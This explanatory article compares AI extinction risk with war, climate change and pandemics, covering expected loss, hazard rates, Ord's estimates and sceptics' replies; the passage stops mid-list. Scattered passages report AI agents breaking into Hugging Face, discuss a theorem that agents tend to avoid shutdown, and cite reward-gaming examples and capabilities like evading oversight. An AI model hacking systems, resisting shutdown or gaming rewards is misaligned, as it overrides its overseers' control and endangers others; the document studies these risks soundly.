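# AI risk compared with war, climate change and other global threats, and the case for policy on smaller AI risks

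## How threats are compared: likelihood, severity and timing

The debate over how AI risk compares with war, climate change and other global threats is about where governments and societies should put their attention and money. Much of it goes back to a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The statement said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals among the signatories, in addition to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

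The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement agreed only that AI could drive humanity extinct, that the danger is serious enough to act on, and that work against it deserves a place next to work on pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, date or proposed measure, and it does not rank the three threats. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, kept it short to unite experts who might disagree on the specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. The headline of the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the extinction risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The statement itself is about how much attention the danger should get, so a person can accept it without accepting the headline's claim about the size of the danger.

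The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war but does not mention climate change. The words "such as" leave its list of risks open, and the signatories include the climate scientist Alan Robock and the climate writer Bill McKibben. In the discussion of *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum guessed at reasons for the omission, which are not the Center's own account. One thought that AI is more like nuclear and biological dangers because fewer actors control it and the harm could come abruptly. Another expected a comparison with climate change to draw attacks from both American parties, and a third doubted that enough people would sign a statement that put AI on a par with climate change. One objection was that climate change is the only major risk that gets a serious response, so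 treating AI like pandemics and nuclear war is not much comfort.

The sentence sets no order, so agreement with it reveals little about how people rank threats. A voter who would put nuclear war first can agree with it as easily as one who would put AI first. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares three polls that used the sentence's exact wording. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The third poll, in March 2026, surveyed 89 people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Of these, 93% agreed before he spoke and 96% agreed afterwards.

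### Likelihood, severity and expected loss

Likelihood is the chance that a harmful event happens within a stated period. Severity is the amount of harm it would do. Expected loss is likelihood multiplied by severity. A one-in-ten chance of 100,000 deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million deaths both have an expected loss of 10,000 deaths, although few people would feel the same about the two.

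Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, splits the risk calculation into three factors: the probability of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and the vulnerability of what is exposed. For human extinction, the widest exposure is every life that people would otherwise have lived until the sun burns out. Benthall finds this frustrating and points to an old reply that the much more likely exposures are more mundane. Because the factors are multiplied, an enormous severity can outweigh a tiny likelihood, and the severity of extinction depends on whether one counts only people now alive or future generations as well. Two analysts who agree on every probability can therefore arrive at expected losses orders of magnitude apart.

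The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a 35-person group whose report appeared in the medical journal *The Lancet* in October 2026, compared 17 threats by the years of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. It put the potential loss from malicious use of AI at about 10.4 billion healthy years by 2100, close to its figures for obesity and for naturally occurring pandemics, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*. The AI figure is equivalent to about 1.3 years for each of the roughly eight billion people now alive. Extinction well before 2100 would mean losing many times more, so the figure presumably already accounts for a low probability. That would fit Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), which describes both AI misuse and nuclear war as unlikely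 but apocalyptic in scale.

The evidence behind these similar totals is very uneven. Obesity is already widespread, so researchers can extend measured trends. No malicious AI event of global magnitude has happened, and the forecasters who worked with the commission disagreed widely about the chance of one. The expected loss for AI is therefore only as reliable as its probability estimate, which is weaker than the estimate of severity.

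Severity can also be disputed, even for a threat as well studied as nuclear war. The commission held that nuclear conflict could end the human species. Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future* attributes this danger to particles thrown into the atmosphere, which would block sunlight and disrupt food production. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* flatly denied that nuclear war could cause extinction, and concluded that it does not belong alongside AI. The commenter also complained that the 2023 statement stops short of saying that extinction from AI has a non-trivial probability.

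### Imminence and the hazard rate

Imminence is how soon a threat is likely to do its harm. It is a separate matter from how large the harm would be, and people often run the two together when they call a danger urgent. The hazard rate makes imminence more exact: it is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. (In risk management a "hazard" by itself usually means a source of harm, such as a model able to help make a biological weapon. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the word that way. A hazard rate is a number per year.)

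This example compares two hypothetical threats over the next 25 years. Threat A has a hazard rate of 1% a year. Threat B has a rate of 0.1% a year for the first five years and 2% a year for the next twenty.

The chance that A happens at some point in the 25 years is one minus the chance that it never does. The world avoids A in any one year with probability 0.99, so it avoids A for all 25 years with probability 0.99 to the 25th power, or about 0.78. The cumulative chance of A is therefore about 22%. Adding up the 25 yearly chances of 1% gives 25%, which is slightly too high because a later year counts only if A hasn't happened in an earlier one. For B, the chance of avoiding it throughout is 0.999 to the fifth power times 0.98 to the twentieth, or about 0.66, so the cumulative chance is about 34%.

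| By the end of | Chance that A has happened | Chance that B has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Year 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Year 10 | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Year 25 | 22% | 34% |

Suppose threat A is ten times more likely than threat B next year, but B becomes as likely as A in the tenth year and is clearly more likely over the whole period. If each would kill a million people, the expected loss is about 220,000 deaths from A and 340,000 from B. If A would instead kill two million, its expected loss rises to about 440,000, which is more than B's. The nearer threat is therefore not always the more likely one in the long run, and neither nearness nor long-run likelihood alone determines which threat has the larger expected loss.

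The example depends heavily on the assumption that B jumps from 0.1% to 2% in the sixth year. Much of the disagreement over AI is about whether such a jump is coming. People who expect AI systems to become far more capable and harder to control will predict a similar jump, while those who see no good evidence for it will leave B at 0.1%. At that level, A ranks above B on every measure except possibly severity.

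Published probabilities often don't show how a risk changes over time. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, cite the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic at one in 30 over a hundred years. If the risk is constant, that is about 0.034% a year, or one in 3,000. But the century figure is equally compatible with a lower risk now and a higher one later, so it is not a reliable guide to next year's risk.

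Hazard rates also suit some threats better than others. They suit nuclear war, which either starts in a given year or does not. Climate change and air pollution do harm every year, so it is more useful to measure the yearly loss and how fast it grows. NDTV's *Lancet Identifies 17 Global Threats To Human Health, Urges Governments To Act* quotes Christopher Murray, co-chair of the Lancet Commission, making this distinction among the commission's 17 threats. He said some already impose a heavy burden, while others are dangerous if they materialise.

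Governments may have to act on a threat long before it could cause harm. If protection against B took six years to build, they would have to begin at once to have it ready near the start of the dangerous period, even though A is nearer. Hendrycks made a similar argument in the Center's press release, saying that the public was not thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 and calling for AI safeguards and institutions to be put in place ahead of time.

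### Two senses of "smaller"

People who call an AI risk "smaller" may mean that it ranks below war or climate change. Or they may be referring only to its severity, meaning that the harm would fall well short of a catastrophe, as with fraud, a cyberattack, a power grid failure or discrimination by an automated hiring system.

A risk can be small in one sense only. Suppose that some AI system has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing a billion people over the next 25 years. Its severity is about as high as severity gets, yet its expected loss is 10,000 deaths, and someone who ranks by expected loss would put it low on the list. Now suppose that faults in medical software kill 2,000 people a year over the same period. No single fault comes near a catastrophe, but the total is 50,000 deaths, five times the expected loss of the first risk. The software faults are smaller in severity and higher in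 the ranking. (Someone who gives extra weight to the survival of the species would reverse that order, which is again a dispute about severity.)

A global catastrophe is generally an event that kills or ruins a large share of humanity, but each study sets its own threshold. Chin uses "catastrophic" for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths (less than a tenth of one per cent of humanity) or severe disruption of the social and political order. The same paper defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, including through extinction. The Lancet Commission set its threshold at more than one billion healthy years lost by 2100, a total that smoking and high blood pressure reach without any single event. An AI harm could therefore be catastrophic by the commission's measure but not by one that requires a single great disaster.

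The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement concerns the most severe outcome, extinction. Its original title, *Statement on AI Risk*, could cover anything from fraud to extinction. The title on the Center's current page, *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, fits the statement's one sentence better. Someone who dismisses extinction from AI as a fantasy has not taken a position on AI-enabled fraud.

### Priority and warrant

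A claim of priority is a claim that one threat should receive more resources than another. A claim of warrant is a claim that a threat justifies some policy, because the benefits of a measure against it outweigh the drawbacks. This can be true even of a threat that ranks below others.

A threat's rank among other threats does not determine whether a policy against it is warranted. Suppose a rule requiring banks to check for cloned voices costs $10 million a year and prevents $30 million of fraud. The rule leaves society $20 million better off whether nuclear war is ten times or a million times worse than fraud. Conversely, a threat may top every ranking while nobody has a measure that would reduce it. Whether a policy is warranted depends on its marginal benefit, meaning the harm that the next unit of money or effort prevents, and the total size of a threat is a poor guide to that.

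Ranking matters when resources are fixed, because the voice-checking rule then has to be compared with other uses of the same money. If the $10 million would otherwise have prevented $50 million of harm, that lost benefit counts as a cost of the rule, and the rule no longer looks worthwhile. Nuclear war is worse than fraud, but it doesn't follow that the next $10 million would do more good if spent on preventing nuclear war, or that the money would be spent that way at all.

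The Lancet Commission's selection of threats is closer to a test of whether action is warranted than to a ranking. A threat had to be capable of catastrophic harm, and there had to be policies, funding or innovations that could reduce it. An editorial in the journal said the aim was to prompt action, not to rank the threats. One result, reported by Asianet Newsable, is that holding warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C would save some 1.89 billion healthy years. Because this figure is the difference between two futures, it can be compared with the cost of achieving the better one, which is the comparison needed to judge whether action is warranted.

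People sometimes answer the two questions differently for the same risk. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, advises policymakers to devote most of their time and energy to more urgent AI risks. It also holds that measures to protect human safety will become necessary as systems approach general intelligence. There is no contradiction in giving existential risk from AI a low priority now and supporting some policy on it later.

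Most of the debate involves three views. The first is that war and climate change should take priority over AI because they are already killing people, while the worst AI scenarios remain speculative. The second is that AI deserves equal or higher priority because the harm could extend to human extinction and the danger may rise quickly. The third is that smaller AI risks call for policy regardless of how AI ranks against other threats, as long as the harm each measure prevents outweighs its drawbacks.

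## The view that war and climate change should come first

People who put war and climate change ahead of AI have mostly made their case in reply to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published the first reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, on the website of the AI research group fast.ai on 30 May 2023, the same day as the statement. They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that extinction from AI is not urgent. That July, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a longer case in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, in the magazine *Noema*. Also in 2023, board members of ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, asked readers of The Conversation to weigh the remote possibility of an uncontrolled superintelligence (an AI that outdoes people at almost every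 mental task) against the number of people in danger today.

All three pieces rank extinction from AI below war, climate change and the harm that AI already does through surveillance, discrimination and manipulation. Much of the similar writing that came later compares extinction only with present AI harms, so it is weaker evidence that its authors would rank climate change above AI as a whole.

### Harm that is already happening

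The ELLIS board members cited 3.6 billion people who are highly vulnerable to climate change, roughly a billion who live on less than a dollar a day, and two billion affected by conflict, none of which is caused by superintelligence. Lazar and colleagues said that in 2023 the pandemic was not over, Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine* (Prideaux, 2026) describes a local gathering where people talked excitedly about a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity, while deadly floods in Nepal had already dropped out of the news.

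The ELLIS figures are counts of people exposed to a danger, not estimates of expected loss, and the three groups overlap. Extinction would rank first on that measure because it would kill all eight billion people. The comparison therefore depends on how likely extinction is, and the ELLIS board members call it remote without giving a probability.

A related argument is that people understand the older threats better. The Ethics Centre, which takes the warnings about AI seriously, grants that thermometers, satellites, ice cores and decades of mature science make climate change easy to see and measure. Governments know which emissions to cut and roughly what the cuts would achieve. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) describes pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible concerns than AI doom. Better understanding is a good reason to expect money spent on climate change to have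 a definite effect, but a weaker reason to think the AI risk is small, because a danger that nobody can measure may be larger than it looks. The argument also fits nuclear war badly, because the record of wars between nuclear powers is too short to give a reliable estimate of how often they happen.

### The missing steps

Lazar and colleagues thought that most signatories expected runaway AI to need a major scientific advance that nobody could foresee. Anyone who believed that existing systems or their immediate successors could wipe out humanity, they wrote, should be demanding that companies shut down their data centres. By September 2026 some people inside the industry thought the danger was close. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just left the AI company Anthropic, as saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the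 end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Their opinions don't show that the advance has been made, but critics can no longer answer the warnings by saying that the people who give them think the danger is far off.

Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) describes the extinction argument as "hypotheticals stacked on hypotheticals" because language models would have to lead to general intelligence, which would then have to turn lethal. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

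Vermeer, who works at the research organisation RAND, joined an engineer and a mathematician in trying to work out in detail how AI could cause extinction. All three were sceptical, he explained in Scientific American, but they set that aside and studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering. They could not rule extinction out, but they found that each route needs human action and that anyone attempting it would face serious constraints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Vermeer has since called extinction forecasts "prophecies" because they all rely on assumptions that nobody can test. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, called the sceptical conclusion vastly overconfident and said RAND had omitted much of what worries leading AI scientists. If the assumptions are untestable,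 that also counts against being confident that AI won't cause extinction.

### The Noema checkpoints

Richards and colleagues suppose for the sake of argument that superintelligence arrives, and then ask how it could kill everyone. They reject the idea that cleverer species naturally wipe out less clever ones. In the Late Devonian period, spreading plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction that took three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. When one species does drive another to extinction, they write, it competes for the same resources, hunts or over-consumes the other, or alters its climate or habitat. AI could do none of these things without passing what they call checkpoints, where people would see the danger growing and could step in:

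- **An automated economy.** AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. It would have no reason to treat them as superfluous until mining, shipping, power generation, chip-making and data-centre construction all ran without them.
- **Weapons.** AI cannot physically hunt people. It would need autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, and a government that was building such a system would be cause for alarm even if the AI were stupid.
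- **Energy and data centres.** AI could damage the climate only by using far more energy, and people decide whether to build the data centres.
- **Manipulation.** A superintelligence might trick people into doing these things on its behalf. The authors' answer is to teach people about manipulation by today's AI and build tools against it, as with phishing.

Armies are already giving AI part of the decision about whom to attack. In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Human operators had sent it there, but its onboard chip chose the final target, according to The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026). At the start of the Iran war, also in 2026, the United States bombed a primary school and killed as many as 180 people after the military relied on AI to identify the school as a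 target, the Los Angeles Times reports. The American commander said that humans always make the final decision. Neither case involved weapons of mass destruction, so neither meets the condition that Richards and colleagues set. But both show that war and AI are not entirely separate causes, and a rule on AI targeting would be a policy on both.

Language models have so far turned to nuclear weapons only in simulations. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) discusses a King's College London study in which they did so in 95% of simulated crises. The article argues that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons leads researchers and policymakers to neglect more realistic threats.

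The year's hacking incidents expose a gap in the list of checkpoints, though they do not show AI getting close to running an economy. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without needing factories, weapons or a person they could fool. Richards and colleagues based their list on how animals die out, and it has no checkpoint for software that breaks into other computers. They also assume that people will be watching, but the Los Angeles Times attributes some of the other hacks to managers who left AI systems running unattended.

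### The 2026 critique of instrumental convergence

The checkpoints concern what an AI could do, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks why it would want to do it. He criticizes a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith: (1) by 2070 it becomes feasible to build powerful AI agents; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned agents, whose goals are acceptable to people, are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some misaligned agents seek power over people; (5) this grows until humanity has lost all power; and (6) the loss is an existential catastrophe.

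A chain of six steps is not necessarily improbable. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 1.6% chance, but at 80% per step it has about a 26% chance.

Thorstad attacks the instrumental convergence thesis, which is used to support the steps about alignment and power-seeking. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals will all want certain things, such as power, because these help with almost any goal. He argues that this conflates three claims. It may be true that power would help an agent reach its goals. It is a stronger claim that the agent will pursue power, and a much stronger one that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the last claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, implies catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he does not rob banks, because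 he also cares about other people and the law.

One defence of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that training often gives AI the wrong goals. An agent rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but then collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but sees no evidence that they lead to a willingness to sacrifice humanity, and he thinks language models understand instructions far better than these simple agents did. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

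This is the weakest part of the paper. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of how an agent with access to real tools will behave, and the break-in at Hugging Face is a reason not to rely on such answers. That incident still falls far short of an attempt to disempower humanity.

The other defence is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem in 2021 about an agent that moves between states, each of which carries a reward. They define the power of a state *s* as

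Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and γ, a number below one, sets the weight given to later rewards. E is the average over the reward schemes the agent might have. Roughly, a state has more power if it leaves the agent better placed to achieve whatever goals it turns out to have. The theorem shows that, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, a state with more options has at least as much power. Shutdown leaves only one option, so most shuffles favour staying switched on.

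As a simplified example, suppose an agent can end up in any of five states, one of which is shutdown, and each has a different reward. If the rewards are shuffled at random, shutdown gets the highest one only a fifth of the time. The rest of the time, the agent can get more reward by avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad has three objections:

- The theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and an agent might want to stay on in order to save the whales. It does not show that the agent would want to disempower anyone.
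- The result depends on how one counts the states. Replace shutdown with a closed network of 96 harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep for ever, and the same reasoning predicts that it will go there 96% of the time. If a clever agent would see through this trick, the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.
- Agents do not get their values by shuffling. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

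These objections are strong against anyone who claims to derive the danger from almost no assumptions about AI. They do not show that training will produce good values, which is a question for experiments. They also do not cover people who deliberately use AI to do harm. Lazar and colleagues thought such "rogue humans" were far more likely to cause a disaster, and to do so much sooner.

Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, often name AI as this century's leading existential risk. Thorstad writes that if this risk is doubtful, work on poverty, global health and climate change may become relatively more attractive. For example, if the estimated chance of extinction from AI falls from 5% to 0.5%, the expected loss falls tenfold while the harm from climate change stays the same. Whether climate change then comes first depends on how far behind it was,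 and someone who counts trillions of future lives may still put AI first. Present harms from AI rise in the ranking along with poverty and climate change.

### Limited money and attention

Richards and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that people take cues from one another about what to worry about. They expect talk of extinction from AI to draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises, as well as from AI's present harms. They compare this risk with that of an asteroid strike. A large asteroid has hit the Earth before, yet societies spend little to prevent another and concentrate on problems such as clean energy.

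Some people reply that extinction would be so bad that even a tiny chance of it should come first. Richards and colleagues compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. If a loss is infinite, multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives infinity, which outweighs every other problem. The comparison is a fair objection to arguments that rely on infinite losses. It doesn't apply to Hubinger, who thinks the chance is above 10%, so the disagreement with him is again about the probability.

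Their essay gives reasons to expect a distraction effect but does not measure one. Later experiments have tested for it. The asteroid comparison also supports some spending, since "little" is more than nothing. Richards and colleagues accept this for AI, as they favour some research on extinction and want autonomous AI kept out of the nuclear chain of command. They object only to making extinction a global priority.

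### What AI companies gain

Lazar and colleagues warned against "Prometheans", who want both to profit from bringing people fire and to be trusted as the firefighters. They thought the industry leaders who signed the 2023 statement were proposing rules that would entrench their own power. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper, makes a slightly different charge in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She says executives market their systems as superintelligent while lobbying for self-regulation so that existing laws won't make them liable for faulty products.

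Frightening stories may also be good advertising. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published account of GPT-4 included one such story but left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped produce it. In September 2026 a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale warned of existential risks to humanity. The Los Angeles Times columnist suggests, without evidence to choose between them, that the warning was prudence, "doom-bragging" about the product's power, or an attempt to distract investors from an operating loss of more than $8 billion.

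A company's interest in a claim is a reason to discount its testimony and look hard at the rules it proposes, but it does not make the claim false. Companies can also gain when people dismiss the danger. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the piece in *Noema*, is a vice president at Google, but that doesn't refute the essay. The argument from company interest is also not a reason to put war or climate change first. If Gebru is right, governments should be enforcing the law against AI companies now.

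### What the sceptics want done about smaller AI risks

The missing steps, the checkpoints and the critique of instrumental convergence all concern extinction or the loss of human control. They give no reason to lower estimates of the harm from fraud, discrimination or cyberattacks, which don't require superintelligence. The argument from present harm even supports acting on these risks, because they are already hurting people.

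Several of the sceptics have kept their position on extinction since 2023. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor now describe AI as a "normal" technology, akin to electricity, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), and they are expanding the idea into a book for 2027. Hanna and Bender, in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, called for research and policy to stop people from using AI to hurt others. In September 2026, the AI researcher Gary Marcus dismissed extinction by 2030 as an absurd fantasy but said that AI is already causing harm and poses many real risks, as quoted in Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026). Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) makes the same contrast in its title.

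The computer scientist Cal Newport now takes a harder line on AI policy, but he hasn't changed his mind about extinction. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence. He blames the Hugging Face attack on reckless experiments, expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and says that the Anthropic employees' warnings finally persuaded him to call for intervention. Anyone who cites these writers as a reason to leave AI alone until war and climate change are under control is using their arguments against extinction risk to oppose measures that many of the writers want.

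## The view that AI belongs beside or above the other threats

People who put AI beside or above war and climate change mostly accept that those threats do more harm today. They point to how bad the worst AI outcomes could be, how fast the danger could grow, how little anyone has done about it, and how AI could make other threats worse.

The view has supporters outside the AI companies. *When Gates says it you’ve got to be suspicious*, an article reposted by seemorerocks (2026), reports that Bill Gates told a New York Times podcast in late September 2026 that AI "makes nuclear weapons look like nothing". He reasoned that a bomb takes rare materials, enrichment plants and a state's budget, while one person with access to an advanced model could get help with making a pathogen. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that the Lancet Commission picked out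 nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as the threats on its list that could lead to human extinction within 75 years, and listed climate change among the catastrophic threats instead.

The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Some of the people who fear AI most are now the companies' harshest critics. Mekelberg's *AI should be about humans harnessing machines* quotes Jacob Coxon, who accused AI developers of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. That accusation is hard to read as advertising. Mekelberg takes the warnings seriously, but would first consider the entry-level jobs that AI could eliminate. President Trump has called concerns about AI safety a "hoax", according to the article about Gates.

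### Toby Ord's estimates

The best-known figures for this view come from Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated the chance that each of several threats would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. His estimate for AI was one in ten, which includes the chance of a permanent collapse or dystopia as well as human extinction.

| Threat | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years (2020) | Direction of change by 2024, in his view |
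|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |

Ord put the total from all sources at one in six, and thought that AI contributed more than everything else combined.

These figures are Ord's own judgement. For AI, he started from what he took to be the expert community's view, that AI has roughly an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. His overall risk of one in ten then implies a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if that happens. The one-in-five figure rests on argument, mostly about an AI that seizes control, because there are no past cases to count. He put the risk from nuclear war a hundred times lower, partly because he knew of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with existing arsenals to human extinction. He attributed much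 of the existential risk from climate change to extreme cases, where people emit far more carbon than expected or the planet warms more in response.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gave no new risk estimates because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had changed much. He thought the climate risk had fallen because emissions were no longer following the worst standard scenario. Climate scientists had also narrowed their range for the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought the nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race, as the last big US–Russian arms treaty was due to expire in February 2026.

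Ord found it somewhat reassuring that the leading AI systems were now language models. They learn from a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong, and unlike the game-playing programs he had worried about in 2020, they are not inherently agents. He added that people would probably turn them into agents. People have since done so, and some of those agents broke into Hugging Face, so the second reason is now less reassuring.

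Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if the AI figure were three times too high and the nuclear figure three times too low, AI would still be about ten times riskier, at 1 in 30 against about 1 in 330. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post by a researcher at Convergence Analysis, doubts that anyone can know such risks even to the right order of magnitude. Larger errors would matter most for AI, because an estimate of one in ten can be a hundred times too high but not a hundred times too low. If it were a hundred times too high, AI would be level with nuclear war and climate change. The post also points out that Ord never defines "unaligned AI" precisely, so it is unclear whether his figure includes the risk from people who deliberately misuse a system that obeys them.

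The table also understates the risk from war. In the book, Ord guesses that existential risk over the century would fall by about a tenth if the great powers were certain not to fight each other, since war makes many other dangers worse. A tenth of his total estimate of one in six is about 1.7%, or 17 times his figure for nuclear war alone. By this measure, the risk from AI is about six times the risk from war, instead of a hundred times.

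### Harm that cannot be undone

The argument from severity depends on whether people could recover from a disaster. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. Europe, for example, recovered from the Black Death, which killed a third of its people. An existential catastrophe leaves no chance to recover or learn from the mistake, so prevention has to work the first time. People might survive such a catastrophe but permanently lose control to AI systems, or live under a dictatorship that AI helped to build and nobody could remove.

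Most wars and most climate outcomes would leave survivors who could rebuild. Grey and Segerie cite research that finds an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation extremely unlikely. That supports ranking AI above climate change, but it also weakens the case for ranking many AI disasters that high. If people can rebuild after a nuclear war, they can presumably rebuild after a cyberattack that cripples a country's banks and power stations. The severity argument therefore applies only to extinction and permanent loss of control, which are also the outcomes whose probability is most in doubt.

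It also distinguishes AI less clearly from nuclear war than from climate change. If the Lancet Commission is right that a nuclear famine could cause extinction, nuclear war belongs in the same class as the worst AI outcomes.

The chance of recovery matters most to people who give weight to future generations. A 10% chance of a war that kills 800 million people and a 1% chance of an AI disaster that kills all eight billion have the same expected loss, 80 million deaths, but only the war would leave survivors who could have descendants.

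### Speed and the comparison with climate policy

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 TIME essay, Brauner and Chan argue that there may be little time to prepare. Both were doctoral students who had helped draft the Center for AI Safety's statement and collect signatures. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, who expects that AI could broadly surpass human cognitive abilities within five to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. They write that 20 years is a short time to build the complex global institutions that such a technology needs, and that people who discuss the climate crisis regularly consider effects on that timescale. Gates makes the same point about laws, which take years to pass while AI changes month by month.

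The history of nuclear weapons offers some support for this view. Mekelberg recalls the 1939 letter, written by Leo Szilard and signed by Albert Einstein, which warned President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might be possible. The United States dropped two such bombs six years later, but the main treaty against their spread did not open for signature until 1968.

COVID-19 gives reason to doubt that a clear but limited disaster would prompt governments to act in time. Ord had expected a visible danger to unite people, and for a few months it did, but then the response split along the usual national and political lines. British and American spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointing even after the worst pandemic in a century. The vaccines are a more hopeful example. Experts had expected them to take at least a couple of years, but developers had several ready within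 one.

Governments have also moved faster on AI than the speed argument suggests. Ord notes that in the 16 months before his talk, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the American and British governments each set up a safety institute. But a declaration and two institutes are much easier to produce than binding international rules.

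Acting early is also risky, because lawmakers may prepare for the wrong technology. In 2020 Ord was mainly worried about descendants of game-playing programs, and rules written for those would have suited the language models of 2024 poorly. The case for acting early is therefore stronger for measures that work with many kinds of AI, such as independent audits of AI companies, than for detailed rules about one design.

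Brauner and Chan also want governments to address present and future AI harms together, just as climate policy has to deal with air pollution and today's natural disasters while preventing more extreme weather later. They trace both kinds of AI harm to shared root causes. One is that developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. For example, a health system's algorithm was supposed to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but it used past spending as a measure of need. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them.

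Another root cause is pressure to deploy AI quickly, with little accountability when it goes wrong. The Dutch tax authority used AI-generated risk profiles in the name of efficiency, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan fear that the same causes could lead to human extinction once AI systems are more capable and control much of the economy and the armed forces. They propose four measures:

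- public oversight of the computing power and data used to build AI
- independent audits, with safety standards that governments enforce
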